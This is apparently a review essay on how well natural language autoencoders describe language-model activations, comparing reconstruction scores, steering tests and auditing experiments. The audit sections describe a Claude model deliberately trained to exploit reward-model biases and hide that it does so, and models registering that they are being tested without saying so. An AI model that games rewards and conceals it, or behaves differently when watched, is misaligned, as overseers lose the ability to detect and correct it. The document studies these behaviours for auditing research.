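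The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the texts that had produced the activations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, following instructions to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty later discouraged the verbalizer from drifting from this style. These two steps made the descriptions fluent, so their fluency is not evidence that they are true.

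The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If the reconstructor's squared error is 0.3 on average and the error of always guessing h̄ is 1.0, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries alone.

This score measures how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked separately whether the descriptions were true of the text the model was reading. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the passage never names. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims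 that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to be used to verify any single claim.

A good reconstruction may also fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes edits to a model's activations that were meant to make it behave as if its prompt had contained a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. Edits trained to match the model's output transferred the behaviour more effectively than edits trained to match the activations.

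### Whether a test could refute the description

Šekrst and Geld divide a typical description of an activation into two parts. In "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first part identifies the activation and the second describes what it does. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the first part alone, the second part can be false without lowering the score. It could be replaced with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", for example.

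Above all, they want researchers to test a description in a way that could refute it, and they propose changing the activation to see whether the model behaves as the second half of the description predicts. They also want reports to list the two halves separately, mark untested claims about the model's processing as hypotheses, and publish the rate of false claims about the text. They treat that rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about processing, though they admit that nothing guarantees the two rates are related.

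Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run tests of this kind. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized". Claude then gave the odd number that the user had asked for more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

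Both tests could have failed, so they are better evidence than a reconstruction score. They show that the activation influences the answer in roughly the way the description implies. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that it doesn't establish that the activation is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond to the same edit. A simpler version of the rhyme test, which replaced Claude's activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description, did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

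Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then confirming them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to look for faulty training examples, and they found English prompts paired with replies in other languages. Šekrst and Geld consider this approach good practice, but point out that it is hardest to follow when people most want to use NLAs, such as when they suspect a model is hiding something.

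One such case is whether a model knows that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLAs indicated this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal signal for being tested, and it stayed level or fell when they made prompts more realistic. But an activation that registered only the artificial style of a test could produce the same pattern. The results therefore support the claim that something in the model responds to signs of a test better than they support the claim that the model believes it is being tested.

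*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports an attempt to make the descriptions more truthful. One of the two researchers also worked on the original NLAs. For a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims checkable against the text, so it leaves claims about the reasoning of the model being explained untested.

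They also found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's historical period or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument. The mathematics test has its own weakness, though, because a judge decides only whether the method is plausible for the problem, not whether the model used it.

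### Audits of a model with a planted flaw

Researchers can test relevancy by hiding a flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it. This gives the auditor a well-defined problem whose answer the researchers know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had designed for such audits. The model's training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

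The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the flawed model and, depending on the version of the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the flawed model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models. With an NLA, it sometimes did this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version. They revealed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits.

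The NLA was therefore more relevant to this auditor's problem, but the experiment doesn't establish that its descriptions were more accurate. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on the invented documents. A description that mentions the Oxford study might come from that training instead of the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would be a false account of what the activation contained. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether its descriptions come from the activations or from its training.

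The result has other limits. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, so an auditor using that layer would have missed the main clue. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the auditor found. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, it did well by searching, and the NLA added nothing. The team had adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but may have favoured the NLA.

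### Comparisons with simply reading the text

A tool that reads activations is useful only if it reveals something a person couldn't learn more simply. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could identify a blog writer's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. The descriptions included information that Qwen had extracted but that was missing from its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when both were given only the text. Someone who just wants to know about the writer would do better to use a stronger model, but the NLA could still help someone who wants to know what information Qwen has extracted.

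In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to real users' prompts, rather than planting the behaviour themselves, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the original names evidently caused most of the errors.

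They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only claims whose edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, which counted as true, or by at most 15, which counted as false. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult NLAs, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

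None of these tools helped Opus distinguish true claims about Gemma from false ones. The researchers used 1,294 claims and measured how often Opus gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Access to a tool changed this figure by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across all the settings they tried, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better. All four researchers had helped develop NLAs or activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

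The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the detail that the edit would change, but rarely included a statement that one caused the other. NLA descriptions included such a statement for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit actually changed the behaviour. An engineer could learn from a correct description that an activation represents the names "max" and "min", and still not know whether renaming them would prevent the mistake. Poor relevancy to this question therefore does not prove poor descriptive accuracy.

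Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tools that succeed in planted-flaw audits may fail here because training a flaw into a model tends to leave traces unrelated to the current conversation. If a model has been trained to hide the word "ship", an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the text. The names that misled Gemma were in the text, and the problem was to work out which of many visible details mattered. *Pando* also found that sparse-autoencoder features gave no reliable gain over reading a model's answers, although the rules there were planted.

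### Judging interpretability by use

These experiments follow a principle that Singh and colleagues also defended in 2024, that an interpretation should improve some outcome when people use it. Karvonen and colleagues apply it by comparing the same predictor with and without each tool. The principle is useful for a model's internal parts because researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare against. Others can check whether an auditor found a planted flaw, whereas a label can fit a feature of an untrained network and a circuit's score can change with the type of ablation.

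The tools' developers partly accept this. Bazzani and Mossing want training objectives that reward usefulness more directly, and tests that resemble real audits but have known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which a test of predictions doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this defence, by describing four behaviours from the original NLA report to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes the NLA had suggested. Each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator who already has a strange behaviour to explain may therefore need more help choosing between hypotheses than thinking of them. Karvonen and colleagues grant that NLAs could still be useful for scanning many conversations for something unusual. But according to the original report, running an NLA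 on every position of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens takes too much computation to be practical.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of use rely on questions that can be answered without reading activations. Anyone with access to Gemma could edit the prompt and observe the result, and a complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. People most need tools for reading activations when no such experiment can settle the question, as with a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Tests with known answers are only a substitute for those cases, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that failing them is still a bad sign, because the questions have the same form. This is reasonable for questions about why a model did something, but less so for questions about what a model represents, where the same tools have had some success.

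Usefulness can't replace descriptive accuracy. An auditor who catches a planted flaw because the verbalizer has memorized the Oxford study has found the right answer in a way that may not work on the next model. If developers chose tools only by how often auditors succeeded, they might select for this kind of luck. They could test whether a description is true by changing the activation and checking for the predicted effect. To find out whether auditors need the description, they could compare the results with those of an auditor who had only the conversation.
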